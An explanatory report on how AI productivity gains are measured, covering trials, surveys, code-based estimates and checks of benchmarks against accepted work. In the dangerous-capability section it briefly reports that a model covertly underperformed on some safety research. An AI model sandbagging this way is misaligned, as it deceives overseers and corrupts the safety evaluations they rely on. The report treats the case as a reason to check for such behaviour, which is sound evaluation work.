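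Still, running agents in parallel can save time that a trial of one task at a time would miss. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes on instructions, the agent works for 50 minutes, and the developer spends 10 minutes on review, so one task takes 70 minutes from start to finish. But the developer can instruct three agents in the first half hour and review their work as each one finishes, so all three tasks are done after 90 minutes.

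| What the evaluator times | By hand | With agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, start to finish | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 17% longer |
| Three tasks, start to finish | 180 minutes | 90 minutes | Twice as fast |
| The developer's active time on all three | 180 minutes | 60 minutes | Time savings factor of 3 |

All three results describe the same developer and the same agent. The transcript method would give roughly the last result. That result shows a larger saving than the middle one because it counts the 30 minutes when the developer has nothing to do as time saved, which is right only if they can use those minutes for something else. Switching between tasks also takes effort, as the fan-out experiments with robots showed.

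METR had a related problem in its second trial. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while they waited for an agent, and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. METR now suggests that trials should let people work on several tasks at once, or give them larger tasks that they can divide among agents.

### Time saved and value gained

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) explains why people can save a lot of time on the tasks they use AI for without producing much more value. When AI makes some tasks take less time, people do more of them, including tasks that were not worth doing before.

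Suppose a developer's usual 40-hour week of work takes 30 hours with AI. The developer uses the other ten hours to build dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. To the company, the dashboards are worth as much as 16 hours of the developer's usual unassisted work. METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift, which give very different results here:

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
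| On old tasks (what the developer did before AI) | 40 / 30 | 1.33x |
| In value | (40 + 16) / 40 | 1.40x |
| On new tasks (what the developer does now) | (40 + 100) / 40 | 3.50x |

METR shows that the three measures come in this order if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce as much value as they can. The developer could have spent the ten hours on more of the usual work instead of building dashboards. With AI, that would have produced the same value as 13.3 unassisted hours, so the dashboards must be worth at least 13.3 hours. They must also be worth less than the 100 hours they would have taken by hand, or the developer would have built them already.

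METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs like these dashboards, which people do only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that such tasks can inflate the figure for new tasks without limit. If the dashboards would have taken 1,000 hours by hand and were worth no more than before, the uplift on new tasks would be 26x, but the uplift in value would still be 1.4x. One of the two economists started building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working one at the first attempt. They note that he had built almost none before, which is evidence that the apps weren't worth much to him compared with the time they took to build then.

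This order does not always hold. If the developer builds dashboards for fun, and they are worth only four hours of ordinary work, the uplift in value is 44/40, or 1.1x. This is lower than the uplift on old tasks because the developer would have produced more value by doing more of the usual work.

The transcript method measures uplift on new tasks, and only on those done with the agent. Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for the whole economy has a similar problem. According to METR, Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that made up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for such tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast. A standard economic formula then gives a productivity gain of about 0.11 × ln 5, or around 17%. The 11% comes from an official list of occupational tasks with broad entries, such as one that covers preparing invoices,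 reports, memos and other documents. Someone who asks Claude for a memo based on material they already have may well get it in a fifth of the time, but that doesn't mean every document in the category is five times as fast to prepare. METR thinks the 17% is probably an overestimate for this reason.

### Estimates from finished work

Much finished software is public, unlike transcripts, so Epoch AI could use it to estimate how much work 41 core contributors were doing on Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. Epoch collected 7,524 pull requests that the project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models from different companies estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch used the median estimate. It then divided each change's estimated hours among the days the contributor worked on it and added up each person's hours for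 each day.

| Quarter | Days of work by a contributor | At least 12 estimated hours | At least 24 estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 24-hour threshold is useful because no engineer could do that much work by hand in a day. The share of days that reached it rose from 2.0% to 8.2% in a year. The 2.0% is only two days out of 101. The share was lower in the second half of 2025, so most of the increase came in 2026. Epoch calculated its margins of error as if each day were independent. If a few very productive people account for many of the 24-hour days, the real uncertainty is larger.

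Individual estimates are rough. The three models' estimates ranked the changes by size in largely the same order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A day's work that one model estimates at 25 hours could therefore be ten hours by another's estimate, and an energetic engineer could do ten hours of work in a day without AI. Epoch also had to infer the days from when contributors saved their changes, so a change that took three days but was saved only on the last would appear to have been done in one. METR's check against human estimates doesn't apply to Epoch's estimates, because Epoch's judges saw the finished code and not the transcripts.

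The data also don't include how many hours the contributors worked, so they can't give a time savings factor. If people worked longer days in 2026, that would explain some of the growth. Epoch describes the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

Some estimates skip the judge and start from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this meant for research. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI does not help with the other half. In a standard economic model:

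research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If half of the time went into coding, multiplying code by eight while other work stays the same multiplies research output by √8, or 2.83. This multiplier stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work. It depends much more on the share of time that went into coding. If that share were 30%, the multiplier would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9.

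Kwa roughly estimates from METR's 2025 trial that AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same job. Dividing by this reduces the increase in code from 8x to about 4.4x, which gives an uplift of √4.4, or about 2.1. AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. After weighing such problems, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 for individual researchers, though others at METR disagree. The company's research as a whole would speed up by less, because it also needs computing power.

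The choice of what to count as finished can matter even more than these adjustments. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study by MIT and Wharton researchers of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the study, agents that worked alongside developers led to 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more software releases.

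*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found one likely cause in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of the time a programmer saved by writing code faster was offset by colleagues' extra review time, which a measure of the programmer's own hours would not include.

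### What people report in surveys

Surveys can cover any kind of work and are easy to run. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and it asked separately about the value of their work. One value question asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

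The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Task substitution predicts higher answers for speed than for value, and METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. But two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer and did not, so some respondents were probably unsure what they were estimating. On one of the questions, the median estimate of the value multiplier was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x.

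METR doubts that the true gains are this large. In its 2025 trial, developers believed that tasks took 80% as long with AI when they took 119% as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the same error applied here, the 3x speed-up would really be 2x, and a value gain of 1.4x would disappear. There is no strong reason to expect the same error, but the calculation shows how much it could matter. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller value gains than any other group. METR also looked into seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain.

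The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. But surveys can reach people who would refuse to join a trial, and they cost far less per person. In the 2025 trial, METR paid for roughly 490 hours of work at $150 an hour, or about $4,600 per developer. It paid about 70% of the survey's respondents an average of $200 each.

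Companies also survey their own staff. At Anthropic, the median employee estimated in March 2026 that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that companies should disclose when such a survey mostly captures general impressions, and that an outside organisation should ideally run the interviews. Redwood would be most interested in answers from employees who understand exactly how the kinds of uplift differ.

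Even an accurate answer about time saved can omit some of the time and effort that AI use demands. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a survey in which technical staff said they had saved a median of nine hours in the past week, counting only the effect of their own AI tool. The question excluded mental effort and the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Among those who used agents, 31% said their mental effort had increased and 51% said it had fallen. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". Agent users' ratings of mental effort had almost no correlation with the hours they said they had saved.

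Another way to measure AI's value is to ask what people would give up to keep it. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team of ten that would give up four people presumably thinks that six people with agents can do about as much as ten without, which means agents multiply output per person by about 1.7. That is within the range of answers to METR's value questions, although the trade is hypothetical.

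METR asked its respondents what share of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. It considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because employers receive much of the benefit. For a future survey, it suggests taking away some respondents' AI access for a month, so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

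## Testing benchmark scores against work people accept

Surveys are unreliable and trials are expensive, so most people who want to know how useful a model will be at work start with its benchmark scores. A few organisations have checked how well the scores predict usefulness by comparing them with how much of the models' work people accept, or with what models achieve in everyday use.

### How to check a proxy

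The check starts with an outcome that matters in itself, which for the accounting firm could be the share of monthly accounts that a partner would send to the client unchanged. The firm needs the exam score and the partner's verdict for the same models, and ideally on the same tasks, because otherwise a gap between the two could mean that one set of tasks was harder. The partner should not know who or what prepared each set of accounts. Some of the accounts should come from human bookkeepers, because partners occasionally send back good work and the firm needs to know how often.

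The firm can then check the level, the ranking and the trend separately. The level is right if the exam score is close to the acceptance rate. The ranking is right if the exam and the partner put the models in the same order, and the trend is right if both numbers rise at the same rate over time. These invented results show one exam and the acceptance rates at three firms:

| Model | Exam score | Accepted at firm A | Accepted at firm B | Accepted at firm C |
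|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60% | 30% | 65% | 68% |
| 2025 | 70% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 2026 | 80% | 50% | 85% | 72% |

At firm A, only the level is wrong. The exam score is 30 points too high every year, so the firm can subtract 30. At firm B, the average level and the overall rise are right, but a 2025 upgrade scored higher on the exam than the version it replaced, even though it made the accounts worse. At firm C, the ranking is right and the level is never off by more than eight points, but exam scores rose by 20 points while acceptance rose by four.

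A ranking check needs several models, because an exam unrelated to bookkeeping would still put two models in the right order half the time by chance, and three models one time in six. A trend check needs models from different dates, and enough tasks that the change over time is larger than the noise.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would merge

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI stopped using in February, only requires code to pass automated tests. Maintainers usually want more before they merge a change into the official version of the software. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards.

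Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 of its tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed every patch that passed the automated tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected the rest.

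The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. Some of the rejections probably reflect taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment is fair if maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person. It would be too generous if they also approve some bad patches.

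Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points), so the benchmark clearly fails the level check. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Automated tests can also reject valid patches, as OpenAI found on the same benchmark. If this were common, METR's assumption about failed patches would make the merge rate too low. METR had the maintainers review a sample of failed patches covering 27 tasks, and only one task had a valid patch. OpenAI found the problem more often, but it looked mainly at tasks that a model had repeatedly failed.

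The ranking check is less conclusive, because the benchmark barely separates the three newest models. Of the 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Yet METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models, a difference the benchmark scores don't reflect.

Scores on the two standards also improved at different times. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the number of tasks with passing tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, only three more tasks passed, and most of the improvement was in code quality.

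Over the whole period, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance, and METR calls it weak evidence. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The trend also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or relative to the average. METR's figures with and without the adjustment imply that the benchmark score rose by about 28 points a year and the unadjusted merge rate by about 12.5. The benchmark score averaged about 56% and the merge rate about 21%, so relative to those averages they grew by about 50% and 60% a year. The study therefore shows that the benchmark overstated how much of the work was ready to use, but not that it got the trend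 wrong.

METR says these results don't prove a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. Many of the rejected patches had style problems that a sentence of feedback might have fixed, in which case closing the gap would take a few minutes of someone's time. Newer models might also do better.

### Medical chatbots with and without their users

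A maintainer judges code that the model has finished. But people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do, so the outcome also depends on them.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

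| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. The conversations showed failures by both the people and the models. People often left out important details, and when a model suggested the right condition, they did not always include it in their final answer.

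The level check fails badly for identifying conditions, where the gap is at least 60 points, and less badly for choosing an action, where it is at least 12 points. The trial covered only three models, too few for a good ranking check, and took place at one time, so it can't be used to check the trend. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the models' own score for identifying conditions could rise by only another five points, so any large improvement for users would have to come from the conversation, which that score does not measure.

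Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes for the trial: questions from medical exams and language models playing the patients. Neither predicted the human participants' failures. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks with simulated users, such as *JarvisBench*. Simulated users may understand questions and remember relevant facts more reliably than real users do.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

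An organisation that can't afford a trial can give models some of its past work and have people who know that work grade the results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues for doing this more often, partly because benchmark scores have been a poor guide to economic impact. By February 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 had matched human professionals on GDPval, but the economic effects of AI were still muted.

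The essay describes a small trial of the idea. Its author, a member of Epoch's staff, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each of three jobs, and asked whether the result was good enough to use:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, the author still thought it would be easier to start again.
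- ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied an article into a publishing system. It transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

The copying job was mostly tedious clicking and took the author about two hours, yet the agents did very badly at it. Scores on a benchmark of hard problems would have done little to predict this.

In November, Epoch published a larger test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, grading six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

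The index fails the ranking check for this pair of models. It has no natural level to compare with a percentage, and a single round of testing cannot show the trend. The result fits users' complaints about Astra, but it reflects what one research organisation wants from a model. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. Those faults matter a great deal to Epoch but might matter much less to a firm that uses a model to sort invoices.

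Other tests of professional work rank the two models in the opposite order. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments. Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost. On a legal benchmark where an answer with one material factual error scores zero, OpenAI found that Astra passed more than twice as often.

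On Agents' Last Exam, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model. If both models scored 50% on the shared tasks and Astra got full marks on the other nine, its average would rise by 3.7 points. This difference could explain much of the lead, though probably not all of it, and it would not explain the legal result. It seems more likely that the two models are good at different kinds of work. If so, an index that shows a tie is a poor guide for a buyer with a particular job in mind.

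Epoch also found that the models rated their own output above better human work. An organisation that uses a model as the grader to save money therefore risks overstating how acceptable the model's work is.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can check benchmarks against a much larger sample of real work, because their researchers use agents all day. In September, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents from January to July. An AI agent read the records, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. According to OpenAI's November update, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

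These averages cover very different kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Narrower categories varied more. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests.

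With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can raise the average even if agents do not improve. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of task, monitoring and code for running models. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%, or about 36%. If its share grows to half, the rate rises to 52%.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Its September post lists technical help and monitoring, the tasks agents do best, among the uses that had grown notably since January. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The bias could also go the other way, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work. Separating tasks by length only partly solves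 the problem, since it still groups a two-hour monitoring task with a two-hour coding task.

Google's data cover only one period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. It finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

### Naam's case that real horizons are minutes long

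In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam compares two estimates of the 80% time horizon.

Naam compares two estimates of the 80% horizon. The first comes from benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each rise of about five points on the Epoch index, so Naam can predict a recent model's horizon from its index score. The second comes from the companies' own success rates, which give horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam finds that the benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's horizon and 41 times longer than Google's, so they must be roughly nine hours and six hours.

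OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 16-minute figure. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour group is about 2.8 hours and that of the four-to-eight-hour group is about 5.7. If METR's S-shaped curve passes through 46% at the shorter length and 35% at the longer one, the log-odds of success fall by 0.46 per doubling of task length, and the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is shorter by 1.386/0.46, or about three doublings, which makes it 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because Naam had adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and this calculation does not. The calculation also extends the curve far below two hours, where the data in these two groups begin. Still, it shows that a horizon of minutes is a plausible reading of the data.

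The argument depends heavily on the 80% bar. METR's latest 50% horizon is up to 27 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. That gap is large, but much smaller than 33 times.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain, because it is predicted, not measured. If the conversion from index points were off by five points, the ratio would double or halve. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is Claude Mythos Preview's, at four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Models have improved since then, so the true ratio today is probably higher than 15.

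One reply is that OpenAI's researchers know their own code, whereas METR times outsiders. In METR's small experiment, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Naam allows for familiarity making up to a tenfold difference, but points out that the gaps of 33 and 41 times are well beyond that. Adjusting for METR's full range would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. At the 50% bar, familiarity could explain the whole 12-fold gap.

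However, this reply works only if OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own staff would need. OpenAI describes them as a classifier's estimates of how long a person would take. If those estimates assume a good engineer who is new to the code, both estimates use the same scale, and familiarity can't explain any difference between them. METR's transcript study gives reason to suspect this, because GPT-5's time estimates were usually longer than those of the staff who had done the work. OpenAI could settle much of this by having some of its researchers time a sample of the tasks.

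Another reply is that real requests are often ambiguous, and some are impossible. Benchmark builders try to remove such tasks, but an agent at work still receives them. This matters far more when the target success rate is 80% than when it is 50%. If nobody could have completed 15% of the requests, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would reach only 80%.

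The table applies the same rough calculation to OpenAI's March and October figures, first as published and then on the assumption that 15% of requests were impossible:

| OpenAI's horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as published | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| 80%, as published | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |
| 50%, if 15% were impossible | 65 minutes | 3.5 hours | 3.2x |
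| 80%, if 15% were impossible | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.9x |

Correcting for impossible requests at this rate would double the 80% horizon in October. That would halve the gap if Naam had not already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and errors in the agents' tools. This reply therefore does little to weaken the 33 unless that adjustment was much too small.

Differences in the meaning of "success" are harder to deal with. OpenAI's November figures count a task as a success only if the agent finished it without help, so even one short correction rules it out. According to the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents would have succeeded at more than 70% of such tasks when help was allowed, compared with 35% without it. A researcher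 who saves five hours by spending a minute on a correction would probably consider the task a success.

The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier could not judge 30 of 100 tasks and the agent succeeded at 46% of the other 70, or about 32. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. A benchmark counts a task as successful when its tests pass, but a research task may have no clear outcome for weeks.

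The gap may also have more to do with the kind of task than with the difference between benchmarks and reality. Epoch AI's February essay cites METR's finding that horizons for computer use based on images of the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline horizons for software. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. Both horizons come from benchmarks, so a ratio of 33 does not by itself show that benchmarks have failed. It could mean that METR's main tasks do not represent much of the work inside an AI company. But a prediction of how useful agents are in that company is just as wrong under either explanation.

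The benchmarks therefore fail the level check for 80% horizons in real research. Differences in familiarity, ambiguity and the definition of success could account for most of the gap, but they are also reasons why anyone who planned around a chart's "nine hours" would be disappointed. Nobody can use these data to check the ranking. OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's nine minutes come from different tasks and methods, so they do not show that OpenAI has the better model.

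Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on the trend. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. At 16.4 points a year, the index would rise by 9.6 points in the seven months from March to October. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown 3.8-fold. In the table, it grew 1.3-fold, or 1.9-fold if 15% of requests were impossible.

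The trend check also fails at the 80% bar, and the evidence supports Naam. It fails by less at 50%, where real horizons grew between 2.6-fold and 3.2-fold, while METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies about 3.8-fold. Agents seem to have become much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but only a little better at finishing short ones nearly every time. Some of that pattern could come from the changing mix of tasks, and seven months is a short period to extrapolate from. A second set of figures from Google would help, particularly if it broke down success rates by both length and kind of work.

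## Matching the measures to the decision

A measure can fail some of these checks and still be good enough for a particular decision. A benchmark that exaggerates how much of a model's work people will accept is a poor guide for a buyer, but a developer looking for dangerous abilities may not mind the exaggeration, because underestimating the model would be a worse mistake.

### Could the model do something dangerous?

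Before releasing a model, a developer may need to know whether it could help someone break into a power company's network. The relevant measure is the most the model can do under strong elicitation, when testers make a serious effort to get its best performance. They give the model a good harness, a large token budget and many attempts. They also use a version that does not refuse, because a test that the model refuses measures its safeguards, which an attacker may get around.

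Low everyday use does not show that attacks would rarely succeed. Suppose a developer searches ten million conversations and finds no successful attack. If only 20 users tried one and the model refused 18 of them, the logs contain two real attempts. Two failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%. If 60 attempts under strong elicitation all failed, the upper limit would fall to about 5%. Even a 5% chance per attempt gives an attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

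These limits assume that the model did its best. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on some safety research, which is a reason to check for signs that a model is holding back.

The attacker's own skill matters too. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, point out that tests for misuse, such as help with designing a bioweapon, are in essence tests of a person and an AI together, and argue that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Testing the AI alone can also overestimate what people can do with it. In the British medical trial, people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone. A developer who needs an upper bound on risk should run both kinds of test and rely on the more worrying result.

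The decision should change if the success rate exceeds a limit that the developer chose before testing. A result below the limit is reassuring only if a larger budget no longer raises scores, so the developer should report the budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. A saturated test offers no reassurance. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

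### Which assistant should an organisation buy?

An organisation choosing an assistant needs to know how much human time each accepted result takes on its own tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for autonomous work will not by itself persuade companies to hand work over. That caution is reasonable, because the record doesn't show how long a company's staff would spend checking the results.

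Suppose the accounting firm tries two assistants on 200 of its own jobs, assigning each job to one of them at random. Assistant A takes an average of 28 minutes of human time per accepted job, and assistant B takes 22. B costs $600 more a month. If the firm does 400 jobs a month and an hour of staff time costs $60, B has to save at least 1.5 minutes a job to pay for itself.

With 100 jobs for each assistant and a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from 1.8 to 10.2 minutes. The whole interval is above 1.5 minutes, so the firm should buy B. With only 25 jobs each, the interval would run from −2.3 to 14.3 minutes, so the firm would need to test more jobs.

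Even a benchmark that counted mistakes perfectly could give the less useful assistant a higher score. Kulveit and colleagues cite research showing that maximising an AI's accuracy can make the human-AI team less useful, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong. Suppose an old assistant makes ten mistakes in 300 entries, all of them among the 30 foreign-currency invoices. The accountant checks only those invoices, at ten seconds each, and fixes the mistakes in a minute each, which takes 15 minutes in total. A new assistant makes four mistakes, but they could be anywhere, so the accountant has to check all 300 entries. Checking and fixing now take 54 minutes.

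The firm should also run the trial with the people who will use the assistant. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' work. A trial with only senior partners could miss both effects. Along with the time saved, the firm should report its standard for accepting work and any errors found after a job was accepted.

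### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A forecaster asking this question needs to measure how fast models are improving, how much AI helps researchers, and how much the company spends on staff and computing, since higher spending could also explain faster progress.

The most thorough attempt to combine them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data that included scores for unreleased models, computing figures and staff surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews.

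The answer affects a commitment Anthropic has made. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold with two conditions. Capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in computing or other inputs. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its AI development closely, by the time it reaches this threshold.

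METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the 1.9-fold rise in the capability index, presumably because it also accounts for uncertainty about what the index measures.

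The 1.9 figure depends partly on which models METR included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7 and that METR's is higher because METR added unreleased models. The date chosen for the change in trend can matter even more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes estimates that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. There was very little data after the later break, so one large jump dominated the result.

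METR also warns that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. If the normal rate were a quarter higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. But the index can miss improvements that matter for research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an internal model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month's progress, but made a big jump on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

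The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, lists other interpretations of METR's result, including a one-time jump and developers tuning models to the metrics. Over one year, a one-time gain of 15 points on top of the old rate of about 15 a year would look the same as a doubled rate. The next year, the index would rise by 15 points if the gain was a one-time jump and by 30 if the rate had doubled.

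**How much AI helps researchers.** The available figures for Anthropic measure different things:

| Measure | Date | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day | April–June 2026 | 8x |
| Kwa's estimate of researcher output, based on that code | April–June 2026 | About 2.5x |
| Staff polls on their own productivity | October 2026 | About 12x |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 12x figure comes from informal polls about Anthropic's best internal model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report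 for its sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions.

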